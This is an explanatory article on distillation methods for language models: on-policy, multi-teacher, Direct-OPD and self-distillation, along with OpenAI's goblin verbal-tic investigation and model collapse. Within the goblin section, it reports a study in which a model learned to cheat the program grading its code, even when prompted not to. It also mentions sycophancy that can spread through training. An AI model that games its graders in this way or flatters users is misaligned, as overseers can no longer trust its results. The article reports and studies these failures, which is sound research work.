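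For the last row, the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher. The student answered the chat prompts, which were unrelated to the documents, and the teacher graded every token. This restored four of the six lost points of instruction following. Knowledge also rose by five points, although the teacher was never trained on the documents. The student had probably become better at answering questions with what it had already learned. Thinking Machines doesn't report distilling the documents-only model, so it's unclear whether the method can recover a loss as large as 40 points.

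A related experiment shows why Thinking Machines did not simply fine-tune the student on the old model's answers. The company sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. Instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, even though the training text came from the model's own distribution.

Thinking Machines suggests that sampling noise is the likely cause. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin an answer with either of two words. Six of ten sampled answers might begin with the first word, and training on that batch moves the model towards 60/40. It then differs from the model that generated the rest of the data, so the training has become off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the log-ratio is zero for every token as long as student and teacher agree, so sampling noise doesn't start this drift.

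### Specialists trained from one base

A developer can also train the skills in parallel. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD, the developer trains several copies of one checkpoint with reinforcement learning, each in a different domain. Another copy of that checkpoint, the student, then answers prompts from all the domains, and the specialist for each prompt's domain grades the tokens. The teachers are siblings, and each is also a more skilled version of the student's starting point. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with MOPD.

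Ma and colleagues, who include the team behind Xiaomi's MiMo models, compared the method with several alternatives on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To put the three domains on a common scale, they used

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}},$$

which is 0 for the starting checkpoint and 1 for the specialist in that domain. The table gives the average over domains, and accuracy on the 2026 edition of the AIME maths competition.

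| Method | Normalised score | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 54.48 |
| Specialists | 1 | 63.65 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains at once | 0.882 | 63.75 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 | 61.88 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers | 0.824 | 63.44 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 | 59.58 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 | 63.96 |
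| MOPD | 0.937 | 65.31 |
| MOPD with a larger outside maths teacher | 0.600 | 51.56 |

The last row is the most relevant here. Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths but doesn't share the student's starting weights. The student became worse at maths than it was before training. When the loss covered the teacher's 64 most probable tokens instead of just the token the student generated, training collapsed and AIME accuracy fell to 0.42%. With the sibling teacher, the same loss worked almost as well as the standard one.

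At the start of training, the per-token KL divergence was about 0.19 with the outside teacher and 0.04 with the sibling. The outside teacher also differed in size and training history, so the experiment doesn't isolate shared weights as the cause. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B without such a collapse (*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*). A small initial distance between the models may therefore matter more than a shared origin, which is a convenient way to get it.

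The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 1.8 points, and fell short by 0.8 and 2.2 points on the other two. Some of the gains over the teachers may come from another source, because the advantage in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's log-ratio:

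$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha \hat{A}_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The distinction matters because the log-ratio alone trains the student only to match its teachers. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) describes the teachers as a limit on what the student can learn from the distillation loss, and adds a round of reinforcement learning afterwards to go past it. To get past this limit, Ma and colleagues instead trained new maths and instruction-following specialists from the finished student and distilled again, which raised the student's normalised score from 0.937 to 0.986.

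Specialists can drift too far from the student for it to learn from them easily, even when they share its base. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student recovered the skill of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning, but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek may face a similar problem, since the experts described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) each go through domain-specific fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *No Pain, More Gain* proposes merging the specialists' weights and starting the student from the result, which puts it closer to all of them.

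Researchers also disagree about whether combining specialists works as well as Ma and colleagues report. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and found that a student with several teachers did no better than a student of the best single specialist. The instruction-following teacher's signals were several times more spread out than the maths teacher's, so they dominated the updates, and the student gained little of the maths specialist's advantage. Rescaling each domain's signals by their measured spread improved the result, mainly by weakening the instruction-following teacher's signals.

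This imbalance can itself bias the student, which may take on more of one teacher's habits simply because that teacher produces larger numbers. How prompts are divided among teachers also matters. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, including one for safety and one for abstention (knowing when to decline a question). If each prompt goes to only one specialist, no other teacher can correct its mistakes.

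### Compatible teachers

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, examined why some strong teachers fail. Their student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One teacher, JustRL, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which is slightly better at maths than JustRL. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and JustRL when JustRL was the teacher, but didn't improve at all when the larger model was.

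Li and colleagues compared the teacher's and student's lists of most probable tokens at each position. In successful training, the share of tokens on both lists rose from about 72% to 91%, but in the failed run it barely changed. Training on only the shared tokens worked as well as training on the student's whole list.

Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs a reasoning pattern compatible with the student's and some ability that the student's training hasn't already covered. DeepSeek's two students learned from the same pipeline, so on this view the larger one had nothing new to teach. That is hard to reconcile with its much higher maths scores. The larger teacher's signals also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as JustRL's did. Li and colleagues suspect that its signals for different tokens partly cancelled out when combined into an update, but they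 have not verified this.

The evidence on reasoning patterns is clearer. A small Qwen base model learned more from a 4-billion-parameter base model trained with GRPO than from the standard chat version of the same size, although the two teachers had similar scores. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the chat model's answers before distillation made the chat model a more effective teacher. It also gave the student extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from more compatible reasoning patterns.

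Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, propose a stricter rule, which they call teacher consistency. The model that wrote the student's fine-tuning text should also be the one that grades its tokens later. They tested each combination of two teachers on an 8-billion-parameter student, with these results on AIME 2024:

| Author of the fine-tuning text | Graded by Qwen3-32B (%) | Graded by QwQ-32B (%) |
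|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 66.5 |

Matched teachers did better by 2.6 points on average, and by 2.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter student. These differences are modest for a competition with 30 problems, but they are in the same direction at both student sizes. A mismatch lowered scores more in Wu and colleagues' own method, which saves computing time by having the teacher grade a fixed set of the student's early answers once, before training starts. The 8-billion-parameter student's score fell by as much as 6.8 points with that method.

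The rule is useful but not essential. Wu and colleagues point out that Thinking Machines broke it in an earlier maths experiment, using text from QwQ-32B and a Qwen3 teacher, and the student still improved from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024. A follow-up, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026), treats the problem as partly one of style. When the grader did not write the fine-tuning text, its disagreements with the student include both useful corrections for a particular context and differences that recur whatever the question, and a student that learns the recurring differences is picking up the grader's style.

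### The pull towards old habits

When an earlier checkpoint teaches a model trained from it, the log-ratio is $\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}$, the negative of the change that later training made to a token's log-probability. The teacher therefore penalises every token that later training made more likely, whether that improved the model or harmed it.

Li and colleagues reversed their experiment, using JustRL as the student and its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the teacher. JustRL returned almost exactly to its performance before that training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning had raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 51.3%. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model as the teacher, JustRL fell to about the same earlier level, even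 though that teacher scores higher than JustRL. The drop comes from the teacher's token preferences, so the teacher's test scores don't predict it.

*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) traced the same process in agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. Early in training, the teacher mostly corrected the student's mistakes, but later it weakened good choices faster than it corrected bad ones. After its performance peaked, one Qwen student gained the equivalent of 85.7 tasks and lost 100.7. Of 25 correct actions that the lost tasks had depended on, 22 lost at least half their probability within five updates. The teacher disfavoured 92% of the 25 actions.

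GLM-5's design offers some protection because each checkpoint grades the student on prompts from the checkpoint's own training data, where it should be strong. But if a later stage improved the student's answers to those prompts, the older checkpoint would penalize the improvement. Thinking Machines similarly limited the risk by using only chat prompts in the recovery phase.

A frozen teacher also becomes less useful as the student improves. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, makes this point about self-distillation and recommends letting the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Other developers use the current model as the teacher and give it a hint.

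### Old knowledge and shared blind spots

The formula suggests that the pull toward the teacher should apply to facts as well as habits. Suppose a company changes its chief executive and the student learns to give the new name a probability of 0.90. A checkpoint from before the change might give it 0.05. The advantage is then ln(0.05/0.90), or −2.89, which strongly pushes the student away from the correct answer. Thinking Machines' student kept its new knowledge, but its teacher never graded answers about the documents, so the experiment doesn't test this case. Repeating the distillation with prompts about the documents would show how quickly old knowledge returns.

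An earlier checkpoint also can't correct an error it shares with the student. If both give a false statement a probability of 0.80, the log-ratio is zero and training leaves the statement alone. That this happens often, or more often with a related teacher than with an unrelated one, is an inference. Li and colleagues found that teachers from the student's own pipeline taught it little, which is consistent with shared errors, but they measured accuracy and did not count those errors. The earlier finding that Qwen models agree on most tokens of wrong answers doesn't show whether related teachers share more errors, because it includes no teacher from another family. Comparing two equally accurate teachers, one related to the student and one not, on the student's wrong answers would test this.

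Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring a weakness that specialists pass to sibling models. They trained three maths specialists from Qwen3-8B on different datasets, then distilled each into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On easier benchmarks, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, the specialists scored 11.43 points below the original model on average, and their students scored 8.56 points below it.

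With the stronger Qwen3-32B as the teacher and the same three datasets, the students lost only 2.96 points on the hard problems. This suggests that much of the loss came from the specialists and the rest from narrow training data, though the comparison is imperfect because Qwen3-32B is also four times as large as the teachers it replaced. Wang and colleagues classed a benchmark as hard if any specialist scored at or below 97% of the original model's score on it, which probably exaggerates the specialists' average loss.

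The students forgot less than their teachers in this experiment, so distillation passed on only some of the forgetting. Combining a stronger teacher with broader training data eliminated it.

### Transferring only the change

Feng and colleagues' method, Direct-OPD, uses the comparison between two checkpoints to teach a student. They wanted to run reinforcement learning on a small, cheap model and use the result to improve a larger one. Ordinary on-policy distillation fails at this. When the 1.5-billion-parameter JustRL taught a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, the student's AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50%, because it also learned the smaller model's limits.

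Direct-OPD instead rewards each token by how much reinforcement learning changed its probability in the small model:

$$r_t(v) = \log p_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a good next step from 0.10 to 0.20, while the large student already gives it 0.60. Ordinary distillation computes ln(0.20/0.60), or −1.10, and discourages the step. Direct-OPD computes ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.69, and encourages it.

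The justification comes from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If training maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model, the best possible model satisfies

$$p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the change between the two checkpoints equals $r/\beta$, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The two checkpoints together therefore contain a copy of the reward. Real training need not reach this optimum, so the copy is approximate. A second KL penalty, with strength $\alpha$, keeps the large student near its own starting point $p_0$, and its ideal result is

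$$p_S(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the example, with $\alpha = 1$ and only two possible next steps, the student's probability for the good step would rise from 0.60 to 0.77. Ordinary distillation would instead train the student toward the small model's probability of 0.20.

Using the change that produced JustRL, Feng and colleagues improved three students on AIME 2024:

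| Student | Before (%) | After Direct-OPD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student of R1 | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 |

The last two already outperformed JustRL, which scored 51.3%. The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight GPUs. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training the small model and transferring the change to the larger one also gave better results than training the larger one directly for the same number of steps.

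The reward is less reliable where both small checkpoints give a token a very low probability, because the ratio of two tiny numbers can be large even when the difference between them means little. This may be why training on longer answers did worse. After 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on two years of AIME when it trained on answers of up to 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% when the limit was 6,000. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) tries to filter out unreliable signals by adding a checkpoint from the middle of training and giving more weight to changes that go in the same direction before and after that checkpoint.

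*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a related method, Delta-OPD, on 17 pairs of models. Delta-OPD peaked higher than ordinary distillation in 12 of them, mostly where a weak teacher trained a stronger student. Its advantage was two to four points with the smallest teacher, which had half a billion parameters. With larger teachers, the two methods stayed within about a point of each other, as expected if Delta-OPD mainly helps students get past a weak teacher's limits.

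Subtracting the old checkpoint removes only the preferences that the small model had before reinforcement learning. If the reward favoured a bad habit, the habit remains after the subtraction, and Direct-OPD will encourage it in the stronger student too. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on maths competitions, so they would not have detected most habits of this kind.

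## Model outputs reused as training data: OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, describes how the company traced a bad habit of this kind to a reward. Its models had started to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the habit grew over several releases.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The team didn't find this alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures increased again, and staff looked into which conversations they came from.

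ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which worked through a system prompt. The one called Nerdy told the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. According to OpenAI, it accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate per response, compared with the rate everywhere else, was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

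The prompt encouraged playful language, which explains some of this 78-fold difference. But the same prompt would not explain why the habit grew from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause.

### The reward audit

Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers the models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

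OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 in favour. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time. It would be even rarer with more datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The audit was right to compare answers to the same task, because methods like GRPO learn from score differences within such a group. But it doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. An answer containing it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the answer again would separate the two effects. The distinction hardly matters for what the model learns, since reinforcement learning makes every token of a high-scoring answer more likely.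 But it matters for the repair, because a reward for general playfulness could lead the model to overuse another word later.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that as creature words became more common with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

A single change shared by all contexts would produce this pattern. Raising a token's raw score by $c$ multiplies a small probability by about $e^c$. If training raised the score for "goblin" by 1.01 everywhere, the word would become about 2.75 times as likely, a rise of 175%, whether it had been fairly common or very rare. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, and another reward that was active with and without the prompt could also have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would settle the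 question, but OpenAI has not published one.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues ran the closest controlled experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins, using different system prompts, one of which was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts.

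| Goblin training | Tested with the training prompt | Tested with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| With a system prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| With no system prompt, then with one | 72.8 | 68.0 |

(For the first row, the first column of results uses the prompts from the other two rows.)

The second row seems to count against OpenAI's account, because the habit stayed almost entirely within the prompt used in training. But the third row shows that once a model had the habit in ordinary conversation, more goblin training under a special prompt strengthened it everywhere. If OpenAI's models already had a slight tendency to mention goblins, the Nerdy training could have strengthened it everywhere in the same way, and OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

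These models learned from written examples, while the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement learning test by Zhao and colleagues, a bad habit spread without any such history. A model trained with a prompt for programmers learned to cheat the program that graded its code. It cheated on 49.8% of tasks with that prompt and on 53.6% with one that prohibited cheating. However, a programmer prompt is probably closer to a model's normal behaviour than a nerdy mentor prompt is. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt changed the model's internal activations less.

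They also tested a remedy. They added a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers close to its original ones when the training prompt is absent. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in a Qwen model, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. In the coding test, it reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains.

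### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit too

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. Based on the figures above, the drop should have been about 66% if former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else. But retiring a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and GPT-5.5, which launched in April without the personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

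OpenAI explains this with a feedback loop. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers happen to mention a creature. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so creatures appear in more rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on them mentions creatures even more often in its own rollouts, and the loop can start again.

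Reusing an earlier model's outputs as training data is off-policy distillation, with the earlier model as the teacher. OpenAI passed this trait on unintentionally, unlike the developers who choose old checkpoints to restore a skill. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

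Copying alone shouldn't make a habit stronger. If a model trains on a random sample of its predecessor's rollouts, and 3% of those rollouts mention goblins, it should mention goblins about 3% of the time. But if developers are twice as likely to keep a rollout that mentions goblins as one that doesn't, the rate rises to 5.8% after one generation, 11.0% after two and 19.8% after three. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose which rollouts to reuse.

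Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much the same in experiments. They gave models a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the output was ordinary documents, the trait clearly grew in only 12 of 270 runs. It grew reliably when they trained models to prefer the predecessor's answers over the original model's and started each model from its predecessor's weights. When they restarted each model from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

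This suggests that the goblin habit grew stronger mostly because of the reward, and that reused outputs mainly carried it into the next model. The evidence is indirect, because Roe and colleagues used small models and datasets, and none of the traits they studied was a fondness for one word.

OpenAI's report doesn't establish how much each route contributed. It omits the number of creature examples and the number that came from Nerdy rollouts. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so its training may still have included the Nerdy reward. To measure each route's effect separately, OpenAI would need to train one model without the reward and another without the reused examples, and no one has published such an experiment.

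The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and there is outside evidence for the habit but not for its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written before OpenAI's report, quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which saw the words in its own traffic even though no instruction there discouraged them.

### What OpenAI removed

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the developers added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

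An instruction in one product doesn't change the model's habit in other products. In TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (May 5, 2026), a user describes how a long ChatGPT conversation about a presentation filled up with phrases like "file-format goblin".

### Habits that nobody would notice

People caught this habit because mentions of goblins are funny and usually out of place. OpenAI notes that the habit didn't show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. A slightly greater tendency to agree with the user, or to recommend one type of product, could spread the same way without anyone complaining.

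Even people who knew what to look for had trouble finding the goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked GPT-5.5 ten times to name a creature starting with G and got "giraffe" every time. Ten answers about fantasy and adventure contained no goblins either. The article took these results as evidence against a cause in the rewards, but that conclusion turned out to be wrong. The habit showed up in metaphors, which short, direct questions rarely prompt.

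Counting words in ordinary use works better, but it needs a suitable comparison. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context needs, and notes that raw frequency alone can't identify one. Technical writing, for example, has to repeat its terms.

OpenAI's reward audit could in principle cover every word instead of two, but at the 1.3% chance rate calculated above, it would falsely flag about 130 of 10,000 harmless words. It would also miss any habit that isn't tied to particular words.

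Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, describe a less visible change, which a developer looking only at exam scores would have missed. They trained a small Qwen model on human-written biographies, then repeatedly on biographies that the model had completed from human-written openings. After one round on its own text, the model's score on the MMLU exams had barely changed, from 42.14 to 41.97, but the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's occupations had widened from 13.18 to 15.84.

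The cause of the widening gap is less certain than the paper suggests. The gap had already grown from 10.32 to 13.18 when the model trained on the human biographies, so further training of any kind may widen it. In a second version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked in the second round and fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the MMLU score had dropped to 24.63, about what guessing would give.

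### Model collapse and fresh human data

Model collapse is the general decline of models trained repeatedly on model output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), rare patterns usually disappear first, common ones take their place, and the output becomes more uniform and formulaic.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word belongs in 1% of answers and each model trains on 100 answers from its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the word. If none does, the next model doesn't learn to use it and can't pass it on. Real datasets are far larger, but they also contain many patterns that are much rarer. Xie and Hu report that in a simple model of a training loop with no human data, only one outcome survives in the end, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its original share. Chance would therefore usually eliminate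 a rare word like "goblin", which is another reason to think that a reward drove its increased use. Sampling settings that favour the most probable tokens speed up the loss of rare patterns.

Adding human data in every generation works against both problems. Xie and Hu write the training data at generation $t$ as a mixture,

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda\, p_t,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is human text, $p_t$ is the current model's output and $\lambda$ is the share of model output. If each new model reproduced its mixture exactly, the difference between its use of a word and human use would shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ each time. Suppose people use a word in 0.1% of answers and a model uses it in 3%. After three generations with half human data, the rate would be down to 0.46%. With only 10% human data it would still be 2.2%. A word that the model had lost would also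 come back, because the human text still contains it.

Fresh data can't make up for a bad reward, though. If a reward doubled the word's rate in each generation, making half the training data human-written would not lower it.

The amount of human data needed depends on the task. Xie and Hu suggest limits, such as 30% to 50% model output for models that follow instructions, but they cite no evidence for these numbers. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, kept building up even when 10% of the data was fresh. Adding model output to the existing data instead of replacing that data also helps, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points to theoretical work showing that this prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

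Developers also need to know which of their data came from humans, and this is getting harder to tell as model output spreads across the web. Xie and Hu recommend recording which model produced each example, what settings it used, and which filters were applied. With such records, OpenAI could have counted how many of the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's training data came from the Nerdy personality.

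## The same model with extra information as its own teacher

An older checkpoint or a reused rollout can teach a model only what an earlier model already did. For a model to learn something new from itself, the copy acting as teacher needs information that the student lacks. Developers give the teacher this privileged information as a worked solution, an error message, a hint or a rubric. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 are one example.

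The student first answers the prompt $x$ without help. The same model then grades every token of that answer with the extra information $c$ in its context. The loss is the usual one for on-policy distillation, with $c$ added on the teacher's side:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t}),\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

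The bar over $\theta$ means training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore $c$.

Suppose the problem is 3(x − 2) = 12, and the student writes 3x − 2 = 12. The hint tells the teacher to multiply both terms in the bracket. With made-up probabilities, the signal might look like this:

| Position | Next token | Without hint | With hint | Log-ratio |
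|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "3x −" | "2" | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| After "3x −" | "6" | 0.25 | 0.93 | +1.31 |
| After "3x − 2 =" | "12" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| After a correct solution | "Check" | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.30 |

The first three rows show the method working well. The wrong digit becomes less likely, the right one more likely, and a harmless token stays the same. The last row shows the risk. A model that has seen the hint has less need to check its work, so it also trains the student not to check.

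### The first results

Three groups published versions of this method in January 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher error messages and failed tests from programming problems, or a successful attempt by the student if there was one. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used worked solutions to maths problems, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

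| Paper | Model and test | Before | Other method | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 27.9 | 41.2 (GRPO) | 48.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, three maths competitions | 37.1 | 37.7 (GRPO) | 43.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, three maths competitions | 61.8 | 64.0 (GRPO) | 64.8 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Think, medical questions | 31.2 | 23.5 (fine-tuning on answers) | 43.7 |

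The programming result uses the same 131 problems for training and testing, with some test cases held back. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence of how either method would perform on new problems.

The maths results use the best checkpoint for each competition. At the end of training, the 8B student averaged 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best, while the 1.7B student was still well ahead at 42.5%. The more convincing benefit is efficiency. Self-distillation used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. But each self-distillation step involves extra work, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites a comparison at equal budget in which a step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO.

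The model also has to be good enough to use the information. Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model.

### What the student can't learn

Some of the teacher's advantage is impossible to transfer. Suppose a type of maths problem has two possible approaches, A and B, and nothing in the problem shows which will work. A teacher that has seen the solution always goes straight to the right one. If each approach works half the time, the student that best matches the teacher under forward KL gives each a probability of 0.5. More generally, its ideal distribution is the average over the possible values of $c$:

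$$p^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[p_{\bar\theta}(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big].$$

The remaining loss is the mutual information $I(y_t; c \mid x, y_{<t})$, which measures how much knowing $c$ would help predict the next token. In the example it is ln 2, or about 0.69. *DemoPSD* (2026) points out that no student can eliminate this loss, however capable.

The student in the example solves only half of the problems. It could solve all of them by trying A and switching to B if that failed, but the teacher never has to search, so it never demonstrates searching. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes an analysis that found this kind of failure, in which the student learns an average of many informed teachers and lacks what it needs at test time. The gap disappears if $c$ is the same for every prompt, as with a company's style guide, because the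 student can learn the rule.

When each training problem comes with one fixed solution, the student can also reduce the loss by memorising which solution belongs to which problem. According to *DemoPSD*, the useful part of the signal dominates early in training and memorisation dominates later, so performance peaks and then declines. Zhao and colleagues also warn that accuracy can collapse after about 100 steps.

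Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their signal is biased for maximizing expected reward. Mixing it with GRPO's unbiased but sparse signal helped their smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B one, so an unbiased signal is not always better for training.

### Less doubt and worse maths

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a solution changes the way a model writes. They tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 on 100 maths problems that it found difficult, and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

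| What the model saw | Right (%) | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it wrote after seeing the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain only part of the drop in doubt words, because doubt words also became less frequent, falling from about 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5.

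Imitating this confident style harmed the model. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on 800 correct answers that it had written with the full solution in view, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.79% to 20.21%. When they used 800 correct answers it had written unaided, accuracy fell only to 51.04%. Both sets contained only correct answers, so filtering out wrong answers would not have prevented the larger drop.

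On-policy training had the same problem. With the full solution in the teacher's context, the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the solution made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

To test the cause, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten doubt words during ordinary GRPO. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the damage, but the shorter working may also explain some of the drop in accuracy.

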